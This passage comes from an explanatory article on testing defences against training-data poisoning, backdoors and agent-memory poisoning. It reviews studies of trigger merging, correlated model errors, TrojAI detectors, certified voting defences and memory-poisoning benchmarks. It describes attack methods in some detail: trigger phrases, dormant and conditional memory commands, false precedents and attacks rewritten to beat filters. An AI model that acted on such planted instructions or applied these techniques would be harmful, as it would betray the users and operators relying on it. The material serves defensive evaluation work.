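CE is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model answering clean questions properly. The fraction compares how likely the model is to give the proper answer with how likely it is to give the random words when the defender's trigger is present. The function σ maps this ratio to a number below 1, and λ, set to 0.1, weights the second term. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in the formula, so the method depends entirely on the backdoors having merged.

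Kim and Lee found that, in a model trained on both kinds of poison, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's. The changes that the two kinds of trigger caused inside the model also overlapped by 25% to 37% on average, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

The researchers tested the defence against four triggers: the letters "cf", a particular sentence structure, an inserted sentence about a 3D film, and the style of a question that GPT-4o had rewritten. Each attack poisoned 20% of the training data and made the model either insult the user or refuse to help. On two models with seven and eight billion parameters, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 3.7% or less in every case. It also made the larger model worse at answering ordinary questions. A clean version gave proper answers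 to 90.4% of them, while the defended versions did so for 76.6% to 88.9%.

The trigger "cf" closely resembles the defender's own triggers, so success against it is little evidence that the defence works against unfamiliar attacks. The other three triggers are quite different, so the test does partly cover such attacks. Kim and Lee showed why this is useful by varying the number of defensive triggers on a smaller model. The table gives success rates for attacks that made the model insult the user.

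| Defensive triggers | "cf" | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

The version with one defensive trigger would have passed a test that used only "cf", although the sentence-structure attack still worked almost every time. The failure with six triggers is even more worrying. Kim and Lee think the model had learned to respond to anything odd in a question, including the attacker's trigger.

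Four triggers worked best, but the researchers compared different numbers of triggers only on the four attacks from their main results, and a different attack might call for a different number. They report a similar result with a more natural trigger, but they did not test several attackers at once. The high share of poisoned data may also have helped, since a weakly planted backdoor might not merge with the defender's.

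A stricter test would use a held-out generator, one whose attacks played no part in building or tuning the defence. Suppose the retailer has one generator that plants phrases, one that uses a language model to write natural conversations, and one that deletes conversations in which the assistant refuses a refund. The retailer could build its defence with two of them and test it on the third, then repeat the process until each generator has been held out once. The lowest of the three scores would probably be a better guide to how the defence handles new attacks than the average.

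A generator is no longer held out once the team adjusts the defence in response to its results. The team then needs another generator, and new kinds of generator are much harder to obtain than new attacks. Even a generator from another laboratory can share the old one's assumptions, because it may have different code but use the same learning rates and published triggers.

### The same models

Generators and defences increasingly run on language models, and the more similar those models are, the more blind spots they may share. In *AutoBackdoor*'s main pipeline, for example, the writer and the judge were both OpenAI models. Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies makes the two sides only partly independent.

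*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

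Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. This is awkward for testers, who will want the best available model for both the generator and the defence.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A language model that judges attacks could similarly overlook the same oddities as the model that wrote the attacks, though the study did not test this.

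### Programs that failed together

The idea that developers working separately will make different mistakes is much older than language models. Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write their own versions of a program and letting the versions vote on each result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

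Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages.

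| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in the million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The students' programs were very reliable, but they failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would have. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

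Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. The 2026 repeat used the same specification, so it cannot show whether the finding extends to other problems, but it does show that the pattern reappears when machines write the programs. Programs by models from more than one company drew the wrong circle around three points, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

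Two attack teams that never speak to each other can likewise overlook the same attack, either because it is difficult to think of or because they learned the subject from the same sources. Choosing people with different backgrounds should help, but the students' backgrounds also varied a good deal.

Separation still helps somewhat. When Ron and colleagues had the agents' programs vote in groups of three, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. Voting removed many of the isolated mistakes but not the ones the programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

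Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. A second model family is therefore worth using, but a tester should expect less than the full benefit of independent failures.

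Company names are also a poor guide to which models differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two models' texts compress well together if they share many patterns. The researchers then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. Pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least similar patterns averaged 0.086.

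Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect by the same comparison (0.141 and 0.139). A tester could use the compression method to pick a second model for a generator. The relationship is fairly weak, though, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

Attack generators have an advantage over programs that vote, because only one generator needs to find a weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses because the test was multiple-choice.

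None of these studies measured how well models generate poisoning attacks, so their figures cannot show how much a second generator would add. The retailer could find out by running several generators against the same defence and counting the weaknesses that only one of them exposes. If a new generator keeps finding only what the others have already found, then probably either it shares their assumptions or the defence has few other weaknesses, and the retailer cannot tell which from the count alone.

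## What a score on generated attacks measures

Suppose the retailer's filter flags 92 of 100 generated attacks. The retailer wants to use this result to estimate how the filter would do on other attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this step to a medical trial, in which researchers use the patients they treated to estimate how other patients would fare. They write about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but the reasoning also applies to poisoning. An attack success rate estimates a probability, which is defined only once someone has specified what counts as success, how often each attack goal comes up, and what the attacker knows and can do.

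A generator's specification and acceptance rule fix these things, so scores from two generators usually measure different probabilities. The number of tries per attack also affects the score. A backdoor that works one time in five has a success rate of 20% if each try counts separately, but 89% if ten tries count as one attack that succeeds when any of them works. Chouldechova and colleagues write that such mismatches are common in published comparisons of jailbreaks.

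### Attacks that never worked

Attacks that would fail even without a defence inflate the defence's score unless an acceptance rule removes them. Suppose a generator produces 100 attacks, 40 of which have no effect, and the defence stops half of the other 60. If the tester counts all 100, the defence seems to stop 70% of attacks, when it stops only 50% of those that work.

Such a rule can leave many models over. TrojAI kept 28,235 leftovers in addition to the 19,264 models in its finished rounds. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public catalogue entry for these models, some leftovers were extras, some missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success, and the evaluators held back others for different reasons. Neither the entry nor Reese and colleagues give the size of each group, so the generator's failure rate cannot be calculated from the total. More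 than half of the leftovers come from the March 2021 sentiment round. The total also omits the April 2024 language-model round, which used only a small share of the models trained for it.

A tester could avoid this uncertainty by logging the reason for each rejection. If a generator discards nine in ten attacks because they don't work, the score is based only on the remaining tenth, which isn't typical of what the generator produces.

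### Weak backdoors

An acceptance rule that removes failed attacks usually also removes some that work only part of the time. Suppose the retailer generates 200 attacks, and its filter catches 90% of the 120 strong ones but half of the 80 weak ones. If the acceptance rule discards the weak attacks, the filter scores 90%, compared with 74% on all 200.

Some attackers would be content with a weak backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces for a detector to find.

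The evaluators tested this on models that had failed the entry criteria for two rounds. The August 2023 round used models that answer questions about a passage of text. Poisoned models needed an F1 score, which measures how well answers match the expected ones, above 0.75 both with and without the trigger. The rejected models in the test did well enough without the trigger, but most scored only 0.1 to 0.4 with it. The evaluators ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on these models. ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones, fell by a median of less than 0.05.

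Discarding weak attacks may have made a large difference to scores in the April 2024 language-model round, although it made little difference in the other round. The four best detectors in the April round had perfect scores on the original test models, but their scores varied widely on models with weak backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. There were only 12 of these models, and "weak" meant any success rate below 95%, so some of the backdoors may have been fairly strong.

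A related experiment suggests that weakness alone may not explain why a backdoor is hard to detect. The evaluators trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise when a backdoor was active in 40 models from the April 2024 round. Stronger backdoors were easier to recognise, with a correlation of about 0.8, but much of this correlation came from how the evaluators had planted the backdoors. The probes' best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the target phrase always immediately followed the trigger in training, compared with 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The correlation between strength and detection fell to 0.48 within the first group and was slightly negative within the second.

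A tester can keep weak attacks in a separate group and report the detection rate for each range of attack success rates. The tester should also record how each attack was planted, since differences in detection between these ranges may be due to the planting method rather than the success rate.

### False alarms on clean models

Testers can measure false alarms only on clean cases. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two traffic signs behaves much like one with a backdoor. So does a model with a "natural trojan", a misleading shortcut learned from clean data. For example, a model that sorts aerial photographs might learn that a football pitch means a school, and an army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

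The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In nine of the rounds, such models made up 4% to 14% of all clean models. They tended to have more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately distorted inputs, and in some rounds many of them shared a source dataset. Neither pattern appeared in every round. The laboratory tested many parameters one at a time, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

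The largest group, 36 of 252 clean models, came from the flawed sentiment round of March 2021, so a few of these false alarms may have been correct.

A second study looked directly for natural trojans in the traffic-sign models of September 2022. For each model, the researchers computed patches that would make it misclassify a sign, including small ones that resembled TrojAI's own triggers. Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. Planted triggers almost always worked, but none of the small patches worked more than 80% of the time, apart from those that reproduced part of a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not seem to interfere with the programme's scores. That is reasonable for this round, but only one of its 108 clean models had been misjudged by half the teams, so the study cannot explain the rounds in which one clean model in seven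 was misjudged that widely.

There is even less evidence on language models. A chapter of the TrojAI report covers "natural trojans" in large language models, but its experiments use deliberately poisoned models. Clean language models do have natural associations. For example, the Llama model named McDonald's in a third of its answers about fast food before anyone had poisoned it. A detector that looks for strong links between topics and brands could easily flag that model.

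The generator should produce clean datasets by the same steps as the poisoned ones, leaving out only the harmful behaviour. If the retailer's clean datasets come from a vendor instead, a detector can score well by recognising the generator's writing style. Some of the clean datasets should be difficult to classify. One might contain 200 conversations that mention the spring catalogue and handle refunds properly. Another might cover a genuine promotion in which customers did not need an order number.

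The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on how many datasets are clean. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned datasets and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 datasets are poisoned, roughly as in TrojAI, the detector raises 500 alarms and 450 of them are correct. If only ten are poisoned, it raises 108 alarms and nine are correct, and the retailer's staff would probably soon stop reading them.

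### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose the retailer has checked its attacks, and the defence stops all 300. The true failure rate on the generator's attacks could still be above zero. A defence that fails on 1% of them has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 independent attacks, and a defence with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

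This bound is roughly three divided by the number of attacks. The same rule works for false alarms, so a detector that flags none of 50 clean datasets could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 6%. If three of the 300 attacks had got through, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which generated attacks often are not. Suppose the 300 attacks come from 10 templates, with 30 variations on each. If the defence stops one attack from a template, it will probably stop most of the others, so they add less information than new templates would. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They usually correct for it by dividing the sample size by

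1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 attacks per template and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 attacks are worth about 19 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%.

| Templates | Attacks | Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent attacks | Upper bound if none succeeds |
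|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 2% |

The last two rows matter most for planning a test. Generating ten times as many attacks from the same templates hardly improves the bound, while using ten times as many templates reduces it to 2% with no extra attacks. AutoBackdoor's pairs of products and famous brands, for example, might count as little more than one template.

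These corrected bounds are approximations, because the formula describes how correlation affects the uncertainty of an average and is less accurate when every result is the same. A perfect score also gives the tester no way to estimate the correlation, since there are no failures to compare. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests or show the bound for several values, as the table does.

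The bound also assumes that the tester chose the number of attacks in advance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good loses this guarantee. They developed a bound on the rate of new kinds of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks. It works like a series of bets against each possible rate. A bet gains a little when a test produces no new failure and loses when one appears. Once the winnings against a rate are large enough, the developer can rule that rate out.

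### Kinds of attack that have not appeared yet

A tester may also want to know how much of a generator's variety the test has covered. I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the estimate grew out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The tester sorts the attacks into kinds and counts the kinds that appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds appeared once among 200 attacks, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, of further attacks from this generator would be of a new kind. The estimate uses this fraction because 6% of the 200 attacks would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

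The 6% is a loose figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for the gap between the estimate and the true share. With probability 1 − γ, the gap after *N* independent samples is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

For 200 attacks and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out only true shares above 42%. The formula covers the worst case and the error is usually smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of five points would take more than 10,000 attacks.

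The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind of attack. If every trigger phrase counts as its own kind, nearly all 200 attacks might be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%, but if all phrases count as one kind, it could be zero. The tester should therefore define the kinds before looking at the results.

New kinds of attack may not be dangerous, since the defence may stop them all. Li, Hays and colleagues instead count new kinds of failure. In the retailer's test, this would mean counting only the attacks that got through. If three kinds of successful attack had appeared once each, the retailer could expect about 1.5% of further attacks to beat the defence in a way not yet seen.

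The upper bound on failures and the Good–Turing estimate both describe the generator's output and do not predict what real attackers will do. A generator that only plants phrases could bring both figures close to zero without testing any other kind of trigger.

Li, Hays and colleagues study a different situation, in which developers can test a system on tasks that resemble its future use. They tried their method on records of real sessions with coding agents, and they can also correct for a known difference between the test tasks and real ones. A retailer has no comparable record of poisoning attempts, and the attempts would change anyway once attackers learned about the defence. Its defence failed on less than 1% of the attacks from this generator, but the retailer can't conclude from this that fewer than 1% of attackers will succeed.

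### Defences with a proven limit

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. The filter that limited how far five bad numbers could shift an average is a simple example.

One common method, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. If the winning answer leads the next one by at least 2*k* + 1 votes, no attacker who changes *k* examples can alter the result, because each change can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up.

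Suppose the retailer divides its 20,000 conversations into 100 shards, and 80 models ask for an order number while 20 grant the refund. The lead is 60 votes, so the answer is safe against any 29 changes, whether they are inserted phrases, polite complaints or deleted conversations. But the contractor poisoned 200 conversations, which could reach every shard, and the proof doesn't cover that many changes. Protection against 200 changes would require at least 401 shards with about 50 conversations each, which might be too few to train a useful assistant.

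*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method to models that write text. Text is harder to protect because each token affects the ones after it and the number of possible answers is enormous. The paper distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change the answer at all, and validity means the attacker cannot make the model give a particular harmful answer.

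The difference can be large. If 60 of the retailer's models ask for an order number, 30 politely decline and 10 grant the refund, an attacker who controls 16 votes can turn the request for a number into a polite refusal, which costs the retailer nothing. Making the refund win takes 26 votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker needs to make a chosen answer win by taking votes from whichever answers are in the lead. For longer text, the models vote on one token at a time, and the passage is only as secure as its least secure token.

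Their largest experiment involved an agent that chooses which tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a small model (about one billion parameters) on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. With 500 models voting, the highest possible figure is about 250, so the models must have agreed almost unanimously.

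The agent picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so the certificate often protects a wrong choice. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would remove the delay, but that requires far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

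They also certified chat models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. They tested three models with one to four billion parameters and used only 20 shards, so no guarantee could cover many more than nine changed examples. The table gives the range across the three models. The stability figures come from the strongest of the voting methods they compared.

| What the certificate covers | 1 changed example | 9 changed examples |
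|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 100% of prompts | 42–62% |
| Average length of text that cannot change | About 8 tokens | About 1 token |
| A harmful answer's first token cannot appear | 100% of prompts | 26–55% |
| The same, with one attack spread over a batch of 100 prompts | 100% of prompts | 93–99% |

The last row looks much better than the one above it because the attacker has the harder task of making the same nine changes work on many prompts at once. This is a sensible assumption about someone who wants to corrupt a whole conversation, but the contractor needs only one kind of message to work.

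Ghitu and Wicker also tested a backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. Voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Part of the improvement may have come from lighter training, since each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. The attack was also not designed to defeat voting. This result has the same limits as any other test score.

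The certificates also cover only poison in the data used after pre-training. They do not cover a backdoor already in the original model, because every voter would inherit it. Nor do they cover a poisoned memory or tool description. For retrieval stores, Ghitu and Wicker cite a different method, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2024, which has a model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

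Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open. Each certificate applies to a single input, so a large lead in the vote on an ordinary message does not guarantee a large lead when the message contains a trigger. A retailer using this defence would have to calculate the certificate for every message as it arrived, and decide what to do when the guarantee was too small.

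Generated attacks are still useful for testing a certified defence. Attacks within the budget can expose programming errors, because a correct implementation should stop all of them. Attacks that exceed it can show whether the defence weakens gradually or fails suddenly.

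## Using generated attacks together with a curated scenario set

A generator may never produce the attack that would hurt the retailer most. People can choose curated scenarios more carefully, but a curated set is small and goes out of date. Running both can cover some of these gaps, and comparing their results gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses both have missed.

### What people add by planning and checking

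People who write a case can record how much harm it would do, whereas a generator that finds 30 ways to get a small voucher and one way to get every customer's address will normally count 31 successes. People can also check that a case is an attack and that the scoring program recognises the result. Because the set is fixed, the retailer can use it to compare this year's filter with next year's.

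Curated sets also suit attacks that need several planned steps. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 cases of memory poisoning, sorted by how the harm arises. A single-record attack needs only one false entry, such as a note that the company's software has moved to an address the attacker controls. A multi-record attack spreads the same lie over several remarks that are harmless on their own: there are two systems, the new one is faster, and the new one has this address. A dormant attack stores an instruction that matters only in a certain situation, such as one to send an outsider a copy of each month-end report.

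The researchers tested these attacks on ten language models with a range of defences. One was a consistency check at write time, which examines each record before the agent stores it. Another gave less weight to unreliable sources when the agent retrieved its memories. The last column of the table gives the results when both were combined with a filter for unusual records. Each figure is the share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer.

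| Attack | No defence | Check at write time | Source weighting at retrieval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 3.9% |
| Several records | 51.7% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| Dormant | 76.7% | 27.8% | 71.8% | 14.2% |

The write-time check cut the success of single-record attacks by about nine tenths, multi-record attacks by a little over half, and dormant attacks by just under two thirds. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, because a check that examines one record at a time cannot detect harm that comes from a combination of records or from a later situation. Their figures support a milder claim, since the check still prevented many multi-record and dormant attacks. Still, a test with only single-record attacks would have made the check look almost perfect and the source weighting almost useless.

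The multi-record figures may also overstate how well the defences work. Across the write-time defences, the agent stored the poisoned records but failed to retrieve all of them together in about 39% of multi-record cases. An agent that retrieves records more reliably might be easier to attack.

A generator that writes and scores one record at a time would probably never find the multi-record attack, because each record is harmless on its own and its score wouldn't show that the generator was getting closer. Once a person has described the attack, the generator can easily vary it. Gao and colleagues worked in this order, first defining 100 situations across five areas of work and four types of target, then expanding them into 12,760 cases with different wording. After automatic filtering, people reviewed 2,575 of these for realism, harmfulness and correct labels, among other things, and the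 researchers froze the final set of 1,227.

MPBench, the benchmark that *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* presents, was just as clearly planned by people. It has 3,240 attack cases in six classes, each designed around one weakness in how agents write to memory, and 2,997 harmless cases for measuring false alarms. It separately measures how often the agent stores the poison and how often the stored poison changes its behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that succeed completely. The table shows the results for two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES.

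| Attack class | How it works | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: complete | HERMES: stored | HERMES: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A page tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | The command takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | A claim appears so often that the agent keeps it when it condenses a long session | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
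| Invented fact | A document states a false rule as ordinary information | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | A made-up record describes a past task that went well | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | The agent saves the steps of a task, including a harmful one, as a routine | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but both kinds fully succeeded at nearly the same rate. HERMES was more vulnerable throughout, partly because it loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it.

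The classes also showed where detectors fail. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injected instructions, caught 84.4% of attacks in the first three classes but only 42.5% in the last three, which contain no suspicious command. All these results come from a single language model, and in some cases the researchers put the poisoned text directly into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. So the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

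### What generators add

A fixed set becomes less useful as defences and models improve. AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and attacks from 2024, is an example. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, ran 250 of its attacks against five current agents with no defence, and at most 16.8% succeeded. A simple language-model judge detected all 250 without a false alarm. The researchers then tried 200 new attacks of their own, which hide such things as altered supplier contact details in a file. None of the fixed defences brought the attack success rate below 72.5%. The new attacks may simply be harder, so age is not the only possible explanation, but a company that relied on AgentDojo would have thought itself safe. (Both sets test indirect prompt injection, a close relative of document poisoning.)

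A generator can quickly replace a curated scenario set that is no longer useful, and it can also cover more situations. *SIRAJ*, which describes a system for testing agents, reports that its method of generating starting cases covered 2 to 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes and sequences of tool calls.

Varying the attack text can even change which system looks safest. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found this by combining fixed scenarios with generated text. The scenarios were 155 sequences of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. Each run added one poisoned text to something the agent read and checked whether the text affected later sessions. A language model then rewrote the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs on separate tasks. The table compares the original and rewritten texts on sequences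 that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Runs with any later effect, original text | Runs with any later effect, rewritten | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
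| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Mem0 and Letta had the fewest affected runs with the original text, but with the rewritten text, Graphiti did best on both measures and Letta had the highest share of affected tasks. Anyone who chose a memory system based only on the results with the original text could easily have chosen badly.

The fixed part of the design also affected the results. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. The attack then had no effect on any later task with Letta, but it still worked on the other four systems. A generator that only rewrites the poisoned text would have missed this effect.

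Research outside data poisoning shows another way to combine curated and generated tests. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, using 44 tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentHarm, and 71 generated ones. AgentHarm's tasks rely on a fixed set of tools, so they do not fit a company that has built its own. The generator takes the company's tools as input and writes both the harmful tasks and the programs that check whether the agent has performed them. A second component repeatedly rewrites each request to make it more effective.

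The older tasks connect such a test to earlier results, and the generated ones make it relevant to a particular company. But generated tasks make up 62% of the 115, so a single success rate for the whole set depends heavily on the mix of the two kinds. Mistakes in the generated checking programs would also affect that rate.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Suppose the retailer's curated set exposes 12 weaknesses in its defence and the generator exposes 20. Eight weaknesses appear in both groups, so the retailer knows of 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 different weaknesses.

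The overlap gives an estimate of the total. The generator found 8 of the 12 weaknesses that the curated set had exposed, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all weaknesses, and it found 20, there must be 30 in total:

12 × 20 / 8 = 30

About six would then still be unknown. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

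The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation for the margin of error gives a 95% range from the 24 known weaknesses to about 37. As with the Good–Turing estimate, the retailer should decide what counts as one weakness before comparing the lists.

The larger problem is the assumption that the two sources reveal weaknesses independently. Suppose the defence has 60 weaknesses. Thirty involve trigger phrases, and the other 30 involve subtler triggers that nobody who built the curated set or the generator thought of. Both sources can then reveal only weaknesses among the first 30. If they do so independently, the expected overlap is 12 × 20 / 30 = 8, which gives an estimate of 30 and misses half of the weaknesses.

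Two sources that searched all 60 independently would be expected to overlap on 12 × 20 / 60 = 4. The shared assumption doubled the overlap to 8, which halved the estimate to 30. The estimate also comes out too low, though by less, when some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both sources tend to find the easy ones. The retailer should therefore usually treat 30 as a low estimate.

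The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if the retailer tells its generator to avoid anything already in the curated set. The people who prepare the two sources should therefore work separately until both tests are finished.

### One round of testing

The retailer should first freeze the defence by recording the exact model, filter and settings and leaving them unchanged until both tests are over. If the developers fixed a problem after the first test, the second would measure a different defence, and the overlap would be meaningless.

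An evaluation should run both sets and report the results separately, each with its own margin of error. If the defence stops 45 of 50 curated attacks and 940 of 1,000 generated ones, the combined rate is 93.8%. The generated attacks almost entirely determine that rate, so it hides the fact that one in ten curated attacks got through.

Next, the retailer has to find out why 60 generated attacks succeeded. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Agent Hacks Agent* that attack collections usually record where attacks succeed but not the conditions that made them possible. Two causes might explain 56 of the 60 successes. The filter may read only the first message of each conversation, which would explain 41, and there may be no rule covering discount codes, which would explain another 15.

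For attacks on an agent's memory, one way to find the cause is to remove a record and ask the agent the same question again. Gao and colleagues extend this to pairs of records. Let Δ₁ be the change in the answer when the tester removes the first record, Δ₂ the change when the tester removes the second, and Δ₁₂ the change when both are gone. The interaction between the records is

Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

In the simplest case, the change is 1 if the agent returns to its normal answer and 0 if it does not.

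| How the attack works | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₁₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either record is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the first record matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A positive value suggests a multi-record attack, which a filter for single records may miss. A negative value means that deleting one bad record will not be enough. The average interaction in Gao and colleagues' multi-record cases was 0.176 on their finer scale. With poisoned training data, the computation needed for retraining would limit this measurement to a few attacks from each group.

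People should then check examples from every group. They may find that the remaining four successes were scoring errors, in which the model quoted the refund request without granting it. They should also read some of the attacks that the program scored as failures, because a scoring program can miss successes too. During the same review, they can estimate how much harm each weakness could cause and add the severity ratings that the generator's findings lack.

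The retailer adds one case to the curated set for each confirmed cause. Adding all 41 attacks that exploit the first-message problem would nearly double a set of 50, and that one problem would then dominate the score. The retailer should also keep the old version of the set so it can compare results with earlier years. It should make the two-source estimate before adding any cases, because a case copied from the generator would count as overlap even though it wasn't found independently.

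The developers need examples to fix the defence, but any attack they see has to be left out of future scores. A sensible arrangement is to show them the generated attacks and, for each one, write a new case with the same underlying cause for the curated set, which they do not see.

### Why used attacks have to be retired

CAITLYN, the defence that Liang and colleagues built, adds detection rules for attacks it misses. A language model writes each new rule, and a program accepts the rule only if it catches every example of the missed attack and flags at most one of five harmless texts.

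The researchers split their 200 new attacks into 100 that CAITLYN could learn from and 100 held out for evaluation. After CAITLYN learned from attacks it had missed, the attack success rate on three agents fell from about 78% to about 39%.

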